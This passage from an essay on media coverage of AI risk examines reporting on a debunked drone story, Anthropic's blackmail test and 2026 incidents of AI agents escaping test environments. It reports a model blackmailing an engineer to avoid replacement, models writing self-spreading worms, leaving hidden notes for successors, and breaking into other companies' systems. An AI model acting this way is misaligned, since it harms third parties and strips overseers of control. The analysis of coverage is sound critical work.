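The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* admitted that the outlet did not know when the test had happened or what kind of simulation it was. It also asked why the programmers would only deduct points for attacking their own side when they could have made such attacks impossible. These were reasons to wait, but the outlet published the story without the answers and embedded trailers for *WarGames* and *The Terminator* in it.

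An Air Force spokesperson said that Hamilton's comments had been "taken out of context". That is hard to accept, since the society quoted him at length and his words plainly describe a simulation. Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits the facts better.

Hamilton withdrew his account of the experiment but stood by the warning, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Thought experiments are a normal way to argue about AI. Vice compared the drone story to one that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003, in which a powerful AI told only to make paperclips removes anyone who gets in its way. Reporters can cover such a story as an argument, and sceptics can look for flaws in it. The retraction showed that the Air Force had no experimental result, but a badly designed scoring system could still be unsafe.

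### Anthropic's blackmail test

The test in the third story took place, unlike the drone simulation. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long document describing the model and its safety tests. In one group of tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

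The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. But Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The system card reports that when the model had other options, it had a "strong preference" for ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

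The 84 per cent figure applies only to a scenario that Anthropic built to produce blackmail, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. It is therefore consistent with Anthropic's description of such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk".

Most outlets included at least some of these facts in their articles. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained the two options and gave Anthropic's conclusion, but well below the headline. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) said the test was fictional, although its headline suggests that a real engineer had an affair. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) left the choice between blackmail and deactivation out of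 its headline but described it directly below. The table compares these headlines and the opening of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) with the system card.

| Version | What the model does | Circumstances given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attempts blackmail in 84% of runs | Fictional company; instruction to consider its goals; replacement the only alternative |
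| BBC, headline | "Resorts to blackmail" | Told it will be removed |
| Nolan, headline | "Threatened to reveal engineer's affair" | About to be shut down |
| Axios, opening | Has the ability to "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans" | Faced with shutdown |
| Shibu, headline | "Will likely blackmail you" | You try to shut it down |

Shibu's headline changes the test result the most. It presents a rate from one staged test as a forecast about the reader, so it gets the probability, the conditions and the date wrong. International Business Times UK's headline, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*, mentions the test but turns one fictional engineer into several.

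Axios made two subtler errors in the body of its article. It reported that the model "did start with less drastic efforts" before turning to blackmail. According to the system card, the model preferred milder methods when they were available, but the blackmail scenario ruled them out. Axios also quoted Apollo Research, an outside group that found an early version of the model trying to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for its successors. Axios ended the quotation just before Apollo's qualification that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". It also did not mention that Apollo had told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" in most of the tests.

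Calling the test meaningless would be just as misleading. Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, and it could have accepted being replaced. The system card reports that such behaviour was more common than in earlier models and that the model's greater abilities implied "some potential increase in risk". A month later, Fortune (2025) covered similar tests of models from several companies, and this time explained that Anthropic had left its model "only two real options". Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) advises journalists to draw no conclusions about AI autonomy unless the experimenters disclose how they trained and instructed the system. That is good advice, but the article also argues that the evidence of autonomy disappears once they do. Anthropic disclosed its set-up, which makes the result less frightening but does not invalidate it.

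### Verbs of intention and film images

Researchers and officials also brought anthropomorphism into these stories. Hamilton said that the drone "started realizing" that its operator stood in its way. Anthropic's system card mentions people the model "believes are trying to shut it down". A journalist who repeats these words is quoting the source faithfully.

Some of this language is hard to avoid. "The model threatened the engineer" is a fair summary of an email containing a threat, and "the model produced text consistent with a threat" is clumsier and hardly more accurate. Words for goals can also be useful, because knowing what a system scores points for helps predict what it will do. Words for feelings need more evidence. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for speculating about the frustration that a group of AI agents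 "felt" and for calling the group a civilisation, a term absent from the two technical reports he was explaining. An agent that tries many ways round an obstacle is persistent, but its persistence does not show whether it feels frustrated.

Sources as well as journalists use film images. DailyAI noted that the Royal Aeronautical Society had headed its account of Hamilton's talk "AI – is Skynet here already?", probably as a joke. Jacob Coxon drew a comparison with *Terminator* in 2026. Such references quickly explain what kind of danger someone has in mind, but they also suggest features that the claim may not include, such as metal bodies, hatred of humans and a war. In Hamilton's scenario, the drone attacked its operator to score more points, not out of hatred.

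### How far corrections travel

No study in this area has measured how many readers of a false version later saw the correction, but the three stories show where old versions can still be found.

In 2017, The Register and others corrected the Facebook story within days. Four years later, Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) debunked posts about it that had pictures of frightening robots and had gained hundreds of interactions. That number is small, but the story was still circulating despite the corrections.

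The drone story had a better chance of being corrected, because the person who told it publicly withdrew it within about a day of the first big reports. Outlets could quote the retraction. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, though the web address still contains the old claim. The War Zone changed its headline too, but it kept the claim that "a simulated test saw a drone attack its human controllers" in its opening sentence and put the retraction in the next paragraph. People had also shared a screenshot of the society's account on social media, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The screenshot would not show any notice the society later added to its website. PolitiFact was still checking the claim on Instagram three days after the retraction.

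Most headlines about the blackmail story were incomplete rather than plainly false, so news outlets had little to retract. A log of changes to the BBC article shows that over the following two weeks the BBC edited one sentence, about Anthropic's conclusion on risk, and did not change the headline. Newsrooms have procedures for correcting factual errors, but they rarely treat leaving out a test's conditions as an error.

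### The incidents of 2026

The stories that appeared in July 2026 were true, although readers who had learned to distrust such stories had good reason to doubt them. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment designed to limit their access to the internet. AI agents got out of it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that its models had breached three organisations. By 5 August, Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, had counted at least four such disclosures within a month. One came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear "this clearly, in the real world".

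The events had already happened, and the companies agreed on who had done what and when, so nobody had to estimate a probability. Reporters could still misreport the conditions and intent. The OpenAI models were taking a test of hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards reduced. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* included that condition and OpenAI's explanation that the AI had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". A story that leaves these out makes it look as if the models attacked an unrelated target for no reason.

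The word "rogue" did the most to suggest intent. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word to OpenAI, but the company statements quoted there call the event a "cyber incident" and a "security incident". ndurner, in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, collected other examples, including an Austrian headline about AI that "breaks out". Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, quotes the Associated Press joking that "James Cameron did warn us", a reference to the director of *The Terminator*. *Scientific American* put "rogue" in quotation marks in its headline on the British tests, but the title it supplied for search results and social media, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, omits the word.

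"Rogue" can mean that a system did something its operators had not wanted, which was true here, or that it had acquired an agenda of its own, for which these reports gave no evidence. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, discusses a commentator who rejected the word because the models had not attacked Hugging Face "while twirling their digital moustache". Haggstrom accepts the facts but finds this framing misleading too. The models were still trying to get the best score on OpenAI's test, but in the classic thought experiments about AI catastrophe, the machine also sticks to the goal its makers gave it. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous without ever developing an agenda of its own. A newspaper could avoid the argument by reporting that the models broke into another company's systems to get a better test score, without anyone telling them to.

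Some critics objected to "rogue" because it shifts blame from OpenAI to its models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. Khlaaf considers it convenient for OpenAI to suggest that its models have "autonomy or intent", because this makes the company look less responsible and its products more powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel similarly sums up OpenAI's message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". In Entman's terms, the two sides attribute the same problem to different causes, which lead to different remedies. The remedy may be to stop building such machines if the machine is to blame, or better testing and a fine if the company is.

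Khlaaf and Klingebiel are right that a report should name the company's decisions. But Hugging Face described the attack as autonomous before OpenAI did. Its first announcement called the attacker an "autonomous AI agent system", when Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was and so had no reason to excuse OpenAI. The system's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI, because a company that fails to contain its system is responsible for the harm that follows, even if nobody instructed the system to cause it.

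### Critics' own distortions

In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the journalist Karl Bode, one of the harshest critics of this coverage, mocks the framing of stories in which AI "escaped confinement" like a creature from the *Alien* films, but he accepts that the intrusion happened and calls it "genuinely" fascinating.

A later article, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), is less careful. It accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained "human-level awareness". It then describes Coxon's main concern as the false belief that software "has gone sentient, slipped its leash", is improving itself and is thinking about killing everyone. Coxon had warned of extinction, which does not depend on sentience. Bode's version adds consciousness to the claim, as the invented dismissive distortion of Carlsmith's estimate does. As for the leash, AI agents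 had by then left their test environments several times, as Bode had already acknowledged.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues the opposite, that people were dismissing real evidence. It quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of the company's internal constraints. Reuters attributed this to three people familiar with the matter and said it could not establish whether the notes were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. That qualification is a good model for reporting an alarming fact because it shows readers the limits of the evidence.

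The debunked stories may have made such dismissals more tempting. Someone who remembers that the drone simulation never took place could reasonably doubt the next report of a disobedient machine. But the drone story was debunked because nobody could produce the simulation, whereas in July both the company that built the models and the company they attacked confirmed the intrusion.

### Advice for reporters, and one headline rewritten

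Kapoor and Narayanan's list of eighteen pitfalls, first published in 2022, covers several of these mistakes. CASW's *Researcher encourages journalists to understand varied risks posed by uses of AI* reproduces a slide that puts attributing agency to AI and suggestive imagery among the most frequent pitfalls. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* gives a mild example of suggestive imagery, in which CNN used a picture of a robot arm shaking a human hand to illustrate a story about software that finds patterns in medical images. Putting a picture of the Terminator beside a story about chatbots that trade hats is a more alarming version of the same mistake.

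Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against misstating what a study reports. One *New York Times* article cited research as evidence for machine learning in education, although the research never mentioned machine learning. They also warn against printing a performance figure without stating the conditions behind it. Their example is an algorithm with "90% accuracy" at predicting crime, but the advice also applies to the 84 per cent blackmail figure. They object to calling AI an inscrutable black box because this draws attention away from the developers' choices. Khlaaf makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue".

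None of the eighteen pitfalls covers understating what an AI system did. The omission is understandable because the checklist was meant to counter hype and drew on articles that mostly flattered AI products. But a journalist could follow all the advice and still dismiss the July incidents as science fiction. The five-point test would catch that mistake too.

Shibu's headline is a good one to repair, because it fails on most of the points:

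> New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down

This version passes:

> Anthropic says its AI blackmailed fictional engineer in 84% of tests where only alternative was replacement

The headline names the source of the claim and ties the figure to the tests that produced it. "Fictional" and "only alternative" supply the most important conditions. The past tense shows that this is a result, not a forecast, and the headline describes what the model did without guessing at what it felt. At sixteen words, it is only two words longer than the original. It leaves out Anthropic's instruction that the model consider the long-term consequences for its goals, which belongs in the first paragraph of the article. A dismissive headline such as "Chatbot follows script in staged test" would be shorter but would also mislead readers, because Anthropic wrote the emails but left the choice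 of blackmail to the model.

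## How coverage links AI risk to climate change

Journalists and commentators link AI risk to climate change in four ways. They rank the two threats, compare the warnings about them, blame AI for data centre emissions, and present AI as a solution to warming. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a story that supports one can easily leave readers believing another.

### Which threat is worse

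The best-known comparison of AI risk and climate change comes from an interview Geoffrey Hinton gave shortly after announcing that he had left Google. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) quotes him as saying that he did not want to "devalue" climate change, which he called "a huge risk too", but thought AI "might end up being more urgent". He argued that the remedy for climate change is easy to recommend, because people just have to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

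The Reuters headline kept both "may" and "urgent", so it passes the test for distortion, although it left out Hinton's reason. Other outlets changed his claim more. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, turned "might end up being more urgent" into an unhedged claim that AI is the bigger threat. An infected tooth can be more urgent than heart disease without being a bigger threat to life. The *Fortune* article also stated that climate change "doesn't compare to A.I.", just before quoting Hinton's refusal to play climate change down. HotHardware's *Founding Father Of AI Is More Concerned About Its Impact On Humanity* made a smaller change, dropping "might" from its headline but keeping a "could" in the text.

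To rank the two threats by size, a reporter would have to compare the same outcome over the same period, and even then the ranking would depend on whose estimate they used. Daniel Bressler calculated in 2021 that about 4 degrees of warming, more than most current projections, would cause 83 million extra deaths from temperature by 2100. The AI experts questioned by Karger and colleagues gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by the same year, or 240 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, almost three times Bressler's figure. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent gives about 30 million, well under half of his. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the climate figure leaves out deaths from floods, famine and war, and the AI figure leaves out people not yet born.

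The one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton signed at the end of May 2023 mentioned pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. It introduced its examples with "such as", so it did not exclude other risks, though some readers might take the omission as a ranking too. Not everyone who worries about extinction puts climate change below nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave each a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with one in ten for AI.

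Each of these comparisons also brings assumptions. Nuclear weapons exist to destroy things and all belong to a handful of governments, while AI is mostly a commercial product that millions of people find useful. Daniel reports that Hinton compared AI to the birth of nuclear weapons, and that the investor Warren Buffett borrowed Albert Einstein's remark about the atom bomb to say that AI could change everything "except how men think and behave". Buffett's remark is about how much AI will change and does not estimate the chance of disaster. A pandemic is a better comparison for a system that copies itself, since a virus spreads without anyone ordering it to. Climate change is the closest match economically, because the danger is a by-product of something people want to buy. Magalhães and Smit found that newspapers in three countries use several of these comparisons.

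In October 2026, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* ranked the two threats by attention. Its introduction called both human-caused and frightening, and said AI had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". That claim is about agenda-setting, and it could be true even if AI were much less dangerous than climate change.

### "The same people"

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump published six posts about AI on his social network, Truth Social. Two days earlier Dario Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had then echoed the call. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Trump calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and describing the idea of an AI takeover as "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam". The posts contain all four parts of Entman's definition of a frame: the problem is a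 hoax, the cause is a "SICK conspiracy", the moral judgement is that opponents of AI are traitors, and the remedy is a strong and smart president, which Trump wrote was the only guardrail AI needed.

In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes this as rewriting a complicated debate in "partisan grammar". Trump had already used the word "hoax" for the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, so his supporters knew what to think of anything else he called a hoax. The idea that somebody had manufactured the AI panic was also spreading among his allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

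Trump made the most direct comparison in a post quoted by Eastman (2026) in *Trump Calls AI Panic the Next Climate Change Hoax*. He claimed that those who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood "are the same people" who predicted that climate change would extinguish the world. This is false as a generalisation, because every combination of views has prominent supporters. Hinton worries about both threats, while Trump dismisses both. Bode accepts climate science but ridicules warnings of AI doom. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, dismisses "climate alarmists" but takes the AI warnings seriously because they come from people who have built the systems.

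A week later Trump repeated the claim. *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* (Walker, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "the same people" had once said everyone would be dead in twelve years because of global warming. The number probably goes back to a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The report found that to keep warming to 1.5 degrees, emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030, twelve years away. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that the world had "12 years to limit climate change catastrophe". In Trump's version, the deadline for cutting emissions became a date for everyone's death. This is a distortion by the five-point test, and Trump used it as evidence against warnings about AI.

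Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had helped to start the argument, responded on Fox News. Bode quotes him as saying that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China, and as agreeing that "global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed". This may have been a sensible way to reach Fox viewers, but Coxon defended the AI warning by conceding the climate ones, and he didn't challenge Trump's premise that the public should judge AI warnings by the record of climate warnings. Bode goes too far in calling the remark praise for "climate change denialism", since a person can think doomsday scenarios are overplayed and still accept that humans are heating the planet. Bode also takes the remark as a sign that Coxon may not be a reliable narrator, but Coxon's opinion of climate forecasts is weak evidence about AI.

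Climate reporters also used the parallel. Robinson Meyer's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (Heatmap News, 2026) compared Anthropic with Exxon. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Exxon's scientists concluded that burning fossil fuels would have "potentially catastrophic" effects, and one of them warned that only five to ten years might remain before hard decisions about energy became critical. In both cases a company's own researchers foresaw harm from a very profitable product. But Exxon later spent years casting public doubt on climate science, while Anthropic publishes its warnings. Exxon's scientists also made predictions that others could check, which nobody can yet do with a prediction of extinction. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that between 63 and 83 per cent of the Exxon scientists' predictions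 had been accurate.

Others mainly made fun of Trump. Sinclair (2026) put the ironic headline *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!* above the BBC's account of the posts. Gearino (2026) took the title *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* from the term for the scene in a romantic comedy where the couple first meet. Walker focused on Trump's claim that nobody had died because of climate change, and replied that millions had. These pieces defend climate science well, but a reader could think that they also settle something about AI.

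Conservative outlets responded differently. Eastman endorsed the comparison and wrote of "the climate change hoax" as fact. Mack and Compton's (2026) summary for Fox News, in *Bipartisan, big tech push for AI regulation comes as Trump claims 'hoax'*, put quotation marks around Trump's word "hoax" but not around "past climate scams", and so presented his opinion of climate science as part of the news. In December, *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website known for climate scepticism, argued that national interests lead governments to depart from scientific assessments by exaggerating climate risk and playing down AI risk. Trump fits this theory poorly, since he played down both risks in a single day. His government did not consistently dismiss AI risk either. By November the United States and China were planning talks on AI safety,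 according to Sorace and Price (2026), in *Trump, Xi to discuss AI risks as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*.

### AI as a cause of warming and as a cure

Some coverage links AI to climate change directly rather than by analogy, because data centres use electricity and many power stations emit carbon dioxide. Common Dreams' *Trump's Distinctly Artificial UnIntelligence* (2026), an opinion piece by an 82-year-old writer, argues for this reason that AI is bad news for the writer's grandchildren. Bode writes that the rush into AI has led most technology companies to abandon their already weak climate goals.

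A reporter who links AI to climate change has to explain how large the effect is. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030. Their emissions were about half a per cent of the world total from burning fuel. These figures cover all data centres, including those used for streaming films and storing photographs, so AI's share was smaller, though it was growing fast. A single large site can still strain the local grid and raise bills, so neighbours may have strong reasons to object to it even though it hardly affects the climate.

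How much power AI uses has no bearing on whether it could escape human control. Even a perfectly obedient system could use enormous amounts. Trump's "same people" post linked extinction warnings to complaints about electricity bills, which encouraged readers who found the warnings absurd to dismiss the complaints too. Bode, who thinks the extinction warnings are false, accuses Trump of deliberately mixing them with valid worries about pollution and resources.

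The opposite claim, that AI will help to cut emissions, has some support. The same agency estimated that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI applications, energy-related emissions in 2035 could be about 5 per cent lower. That saving would be several times larger than the emissions of data centres. But data centres are already producing emissions, and the agency warned that nothing currently ensured that the applications would be widely adopted, and that people might respond to cheaper energy by using more of it.

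Reports of AI's climate benefits can also mislead by treating AI as a single technology. Software that predicts how much power a wind farm will produce may be small and use little electricity, while much of the new demand for electricity comes from chatbots and other large models. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi reviewed 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in a 2026 report for environmental groups. He found that most concerned the older, predictive kind of software, and that more than a third cited no evidence.

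Grander promises that a future AI will solve climate change are speculative in the same sense as warnings of catastrophe. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate targets anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold it back. Hinton's remark to Reuters is a fair reply, because if everyone already knows that the answer is to stop burning carbon, a lack of intelligence is not the main problem. AI could make that cheaper, for instance by finding better battery materials. But a machine that could overcome the political obstacles by itself would need to be very good at strategy and persuasion, which are among the abilities that worry people like Carlsmith. Newspapers that report the promise should therefore also report the risk.

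### Where the analogy fails and where it holds

Scientists have measured the planet's warming. The average temperature in the 2010s was about 1.1°C higher than in the late nineteenth century, when the basic physics of greenhouse gases was already known, and researchers can test climate models against recorded temperatures. There is no comparable evidence for AI catastrophe. The case for it rests on arguments like Carlsmith's, on early experiments such as Anthropic's blackmail test and, since July 2026, on a few real incidents. The incidents support particular steps of the argument, such as the claim that a system may pursue a goal in ways its developers did not want, but they do not show that the remaining steps will follow.

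But this comparison pairs the best-established part of climate science with the most speculative part of the debate about AI risk. Human extinction from climate change is speculative too. Kemp and colleagues complained in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had barely studied it. Doyle recalls an ecology professor, Guy McPherson, who predicted human extinction by 2026. It is fairer to compare measured warming with documented AI incidents, and extinction from climate change with extinction from AI.

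In his posts, Trump compares one prediction of the end of the world with another, and both can reasonably be doubted. He then extends that doubt to global warming as a whole, which he calls a "hoax" and a "scam", though doubting it is not reasonable. In September 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences called the evidence that greenhouse gases harm people "beyond scientific dispute", as the LSE noted in response to an earlier Trump claim.

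The analogy works much better for the politics. Suppose Larkmoor expects to earn a billion dollars from a new model that carries a small risk of disaster for everybody. Larkmoor would keep the billion but bear only a tiny part of the disaster, much as a power company keeps the money from selling electricity while the whole world bears the warming. Both have a reason to take more risk than the public would accept. Competition makes restraint harder, because Larkmoor's customers can go to a rival. Trump's argument that America cannot afford to lose the AI race to China resembles the old objection that cutting emissions is pointless while China builds coal plants.

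Both oil and AI companies also try to influence how governments regulate them, though their interests differ. Oil companies gained from reassuring the public. AI companies may gain from reassurance too or, if the charge that their warnings are marketing is right, from alarm. A reporter who learned from the history of climate change to distrust industry reassurance can usefully apply that lesson to AI, but will need to be as careful with industry alarm.

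Climate policy also shows that governments can act before the science is complete. They agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC concluded that the evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. Under the convention, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone could apply the same principle to AI while acknowledging that the evidence is weaker. The principle would not determine how much to spend or how long to pause AI development, and a pause would also delay any benefits from AI.

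### The IPCC and its nearest equivalent for AI

Reporters can check climate claims against the IPCC's assessments. The closest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Founded in 1988 | First full edition in January 2025 |
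| Control of the text | Scientists write it; governments approve the summary line by line | Independent experts write it and decide what it says; governments advise |
| Central finding | Humans have "unequivocally" warmed the planet | Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means at least 90 per cent | No agreed probability of loss of control |
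| Frequency | A full assessment every five to nine years | About once a year, with shorter updates between editions |

The IPCC can state its main conclusion as a fact, whereas the AI report mostly describes a disagreement. A headline such as "Scientific report warns of AI danger" can make the two seem equivalent, because both summarise research by many scientists. Governments also approve the IPCC's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown later, though this has not restrained Trump. The process is slow, and critics say it makes the wording cautious. Slowness would matter more for AI, since even the yearly report, published in February 2026, came too early to cover OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face five months later.

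### Balance when experts disagree

Journalists learned from climate change that quoting both sides can mislead. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as Bias*, sampled 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Where the articles discussed the cause of warming, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to it and the view that it was natural. Giving opposing views equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal is called false balance. Another 35 per cent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, as most climate scientists did. Reporters could follow the professional rule about fairness and still give readers the impression that scientists were evenly split.

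Maxwell Boykoff later found that the practice had mostly died out in American newspapers by 2006, but it can return elsewhere. NCSE's *What We're Up Against* reports that Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave a "both sides" answer when asked whether climate change was an urgent threat. Earlier versions had followed the scientific consensus, and the climate scientist Andrew Dessler suspected that someone had programmed Grok 3 to answer this way.

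The rule against false balance depends on unequal evidence, so a reporter has to apply it to one claim at a time rather than to every story about AI catastrophe. OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face, and an article about the break-in need not give equal space to someone who denies it. Whether AI will cause human extinction is an open question. The AI Impacts surveys showed that neither the worried nor the unworried experts are a fringe, so an article that left out either group would misrepresent the field.

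Even here, a broadcaster who invites one guest certain of doom and another certain of safety leaves out most of the researchers in those surveys, whose answers lay in between. A reporter also can't simply follow the majority, because a survey of opinions about an unprecedented event lacks the kind of measurements that make the IPCC's conclusions trustworthy. People also dispute who counts as an expert. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, because most of their predictions have been wrong. That is a reason to check their predictions, but not to ignore what they know about the systems.

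Linehan (2026) complains in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that media coverage of the AI debate leaves the public "uncomfortably short on answers". Some of the discomfort is appropriate, because nobody has the answers. But reporters could explain more often where two experts disagree. For example, one may doubt that AI systems will ever seek power, while another expects them to and thinks that monitoring will catch them. Readers would learn more from this than from hearing that one is an optimist and the other a pessimist, and they would know what kind of evidence could settle the argument.

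### Borrowed certainty, borrowed disbelief and a contest between causes

Linking AI risk to climate change can distort a claim about AI even when every quotation is accurate, for example by making a speculative claim seem as well established as climate science. The word "denial" can have this effect. Platformer reasonably used "AI denialism" for people who dismissed confirmed incidents, but using it for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent would imply a scientific consensus that does not exist. Comparing Anthropic to Exxon can mislead in the same way, because Exxon's scientists knew that the planet would warm, while Anthropic's researchers only believe that their products could be catastrophic.

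Disbelief in climate change can also carry over to AI risk. Trump invited people who already thought climate change was a scam to think the same of AI risk, without discussing any argument about AI. Failed predictions are especially useful for spreading this kind of doubt, and McPherson's was about to fail as the AI warnings spread. But his mistake is not evidence about whether developers can control their systems. Doyle had McPherson in mind but avoided judging the AI warnings by his mistake, and looked instead at who was giving them and what those people had worked on. It was a start, though a full check would also cover their reasons.

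The last distortion is to treat AI risk and climate change as competing causes, so that concern about one must reduce concern about the other. Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes a community gathering in the weeks after deadly floods in Nepal. A few people there knew people in the region and could not reach them. Others were huddled round a phone, excited by a meme about a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. Prideaux concludes that people find an imagined apocalypse more captivating than a real one. The anecdote is good evidence of what held some people's attention that evening, but the floods might have left the headlines just as quickly without the meme. Testing whether attention to one danger reduces concern about another would require surveys and experiments.

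Treating AI risk and climate change as rivals also changes what people are willing to say. Coxon conceded the climate warnings on Fox News, and Bode held it against him. In 2023, Hinton had tried to avoid choosing between the two by calling climate change "a huge risk too", but Reuters, *Fortune* and HotHardware left those words out of their headlines.

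## Which features of a message make it spread

A headline that ranks AI above climate change is simpler and more alarming than one that calls both a huge risk, and editors may expect it to attract more readers. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind this, mostly on subjects other than AI. They study engagement, or audience reactions such as clicks, shares, likes and replies.

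Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, review this research and conclude that similar kinds of information tend to spread online and offline. In most of the studies they cover, negative and arousing messages, such as expressions of hostility or moral outrage, spread more than others. Arousing emotions, such as anger and excitement, make people alert and ready to act, while sadness and calm do not.

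Clicking on a message, sharing it and believing it are different things. People can click on a story and find it silly, share one to mock it, or believe one and tell nobody. Most studies measure only one of the three, and a feature that increases one can reduce another.

### Negative words and clicks

The strongest evidence about headlines comes from Upworthy, an American website that pioneered click-bait while presenting itself as a source of positive news. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each one to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines that visitors saw more than 205 million times. It used a word list to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones,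 such as "love".

In a headline of average length (about fifteen words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These effects are small. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42 per cent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline.

In these experiments, each visitor saw a randomly chosen headline for the same story. The groups who saw each version were therefore alike on average, so a difference in clicks must have come from the headline. But editors chose which headlines contained negative words, and those headlines may also have been more concrete or more mysterious than the others. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but they could not adjust for every such difference.

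Some of those differences clearly matter more than the number of negative words. One Upworthy headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss, and 0.92 per cent of the people who saw it clicked. Another headline for the same story asked supporters of the troops to spare twelve minutes, and 0.21 per cent clicked. The first rate is more than four times the second, and no plausible number of negative words, at 2.3 per cent each, could explain that gap.

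Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all raise the click rate. Only sadness words did. Fear words slightly lowered it, as did moral words, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The result for fear casts some doubt on the common assumption that frightening headlines attract clicks. It is relevant to coverage of AI risk because warnings of extinction are likely to contain many fear words.

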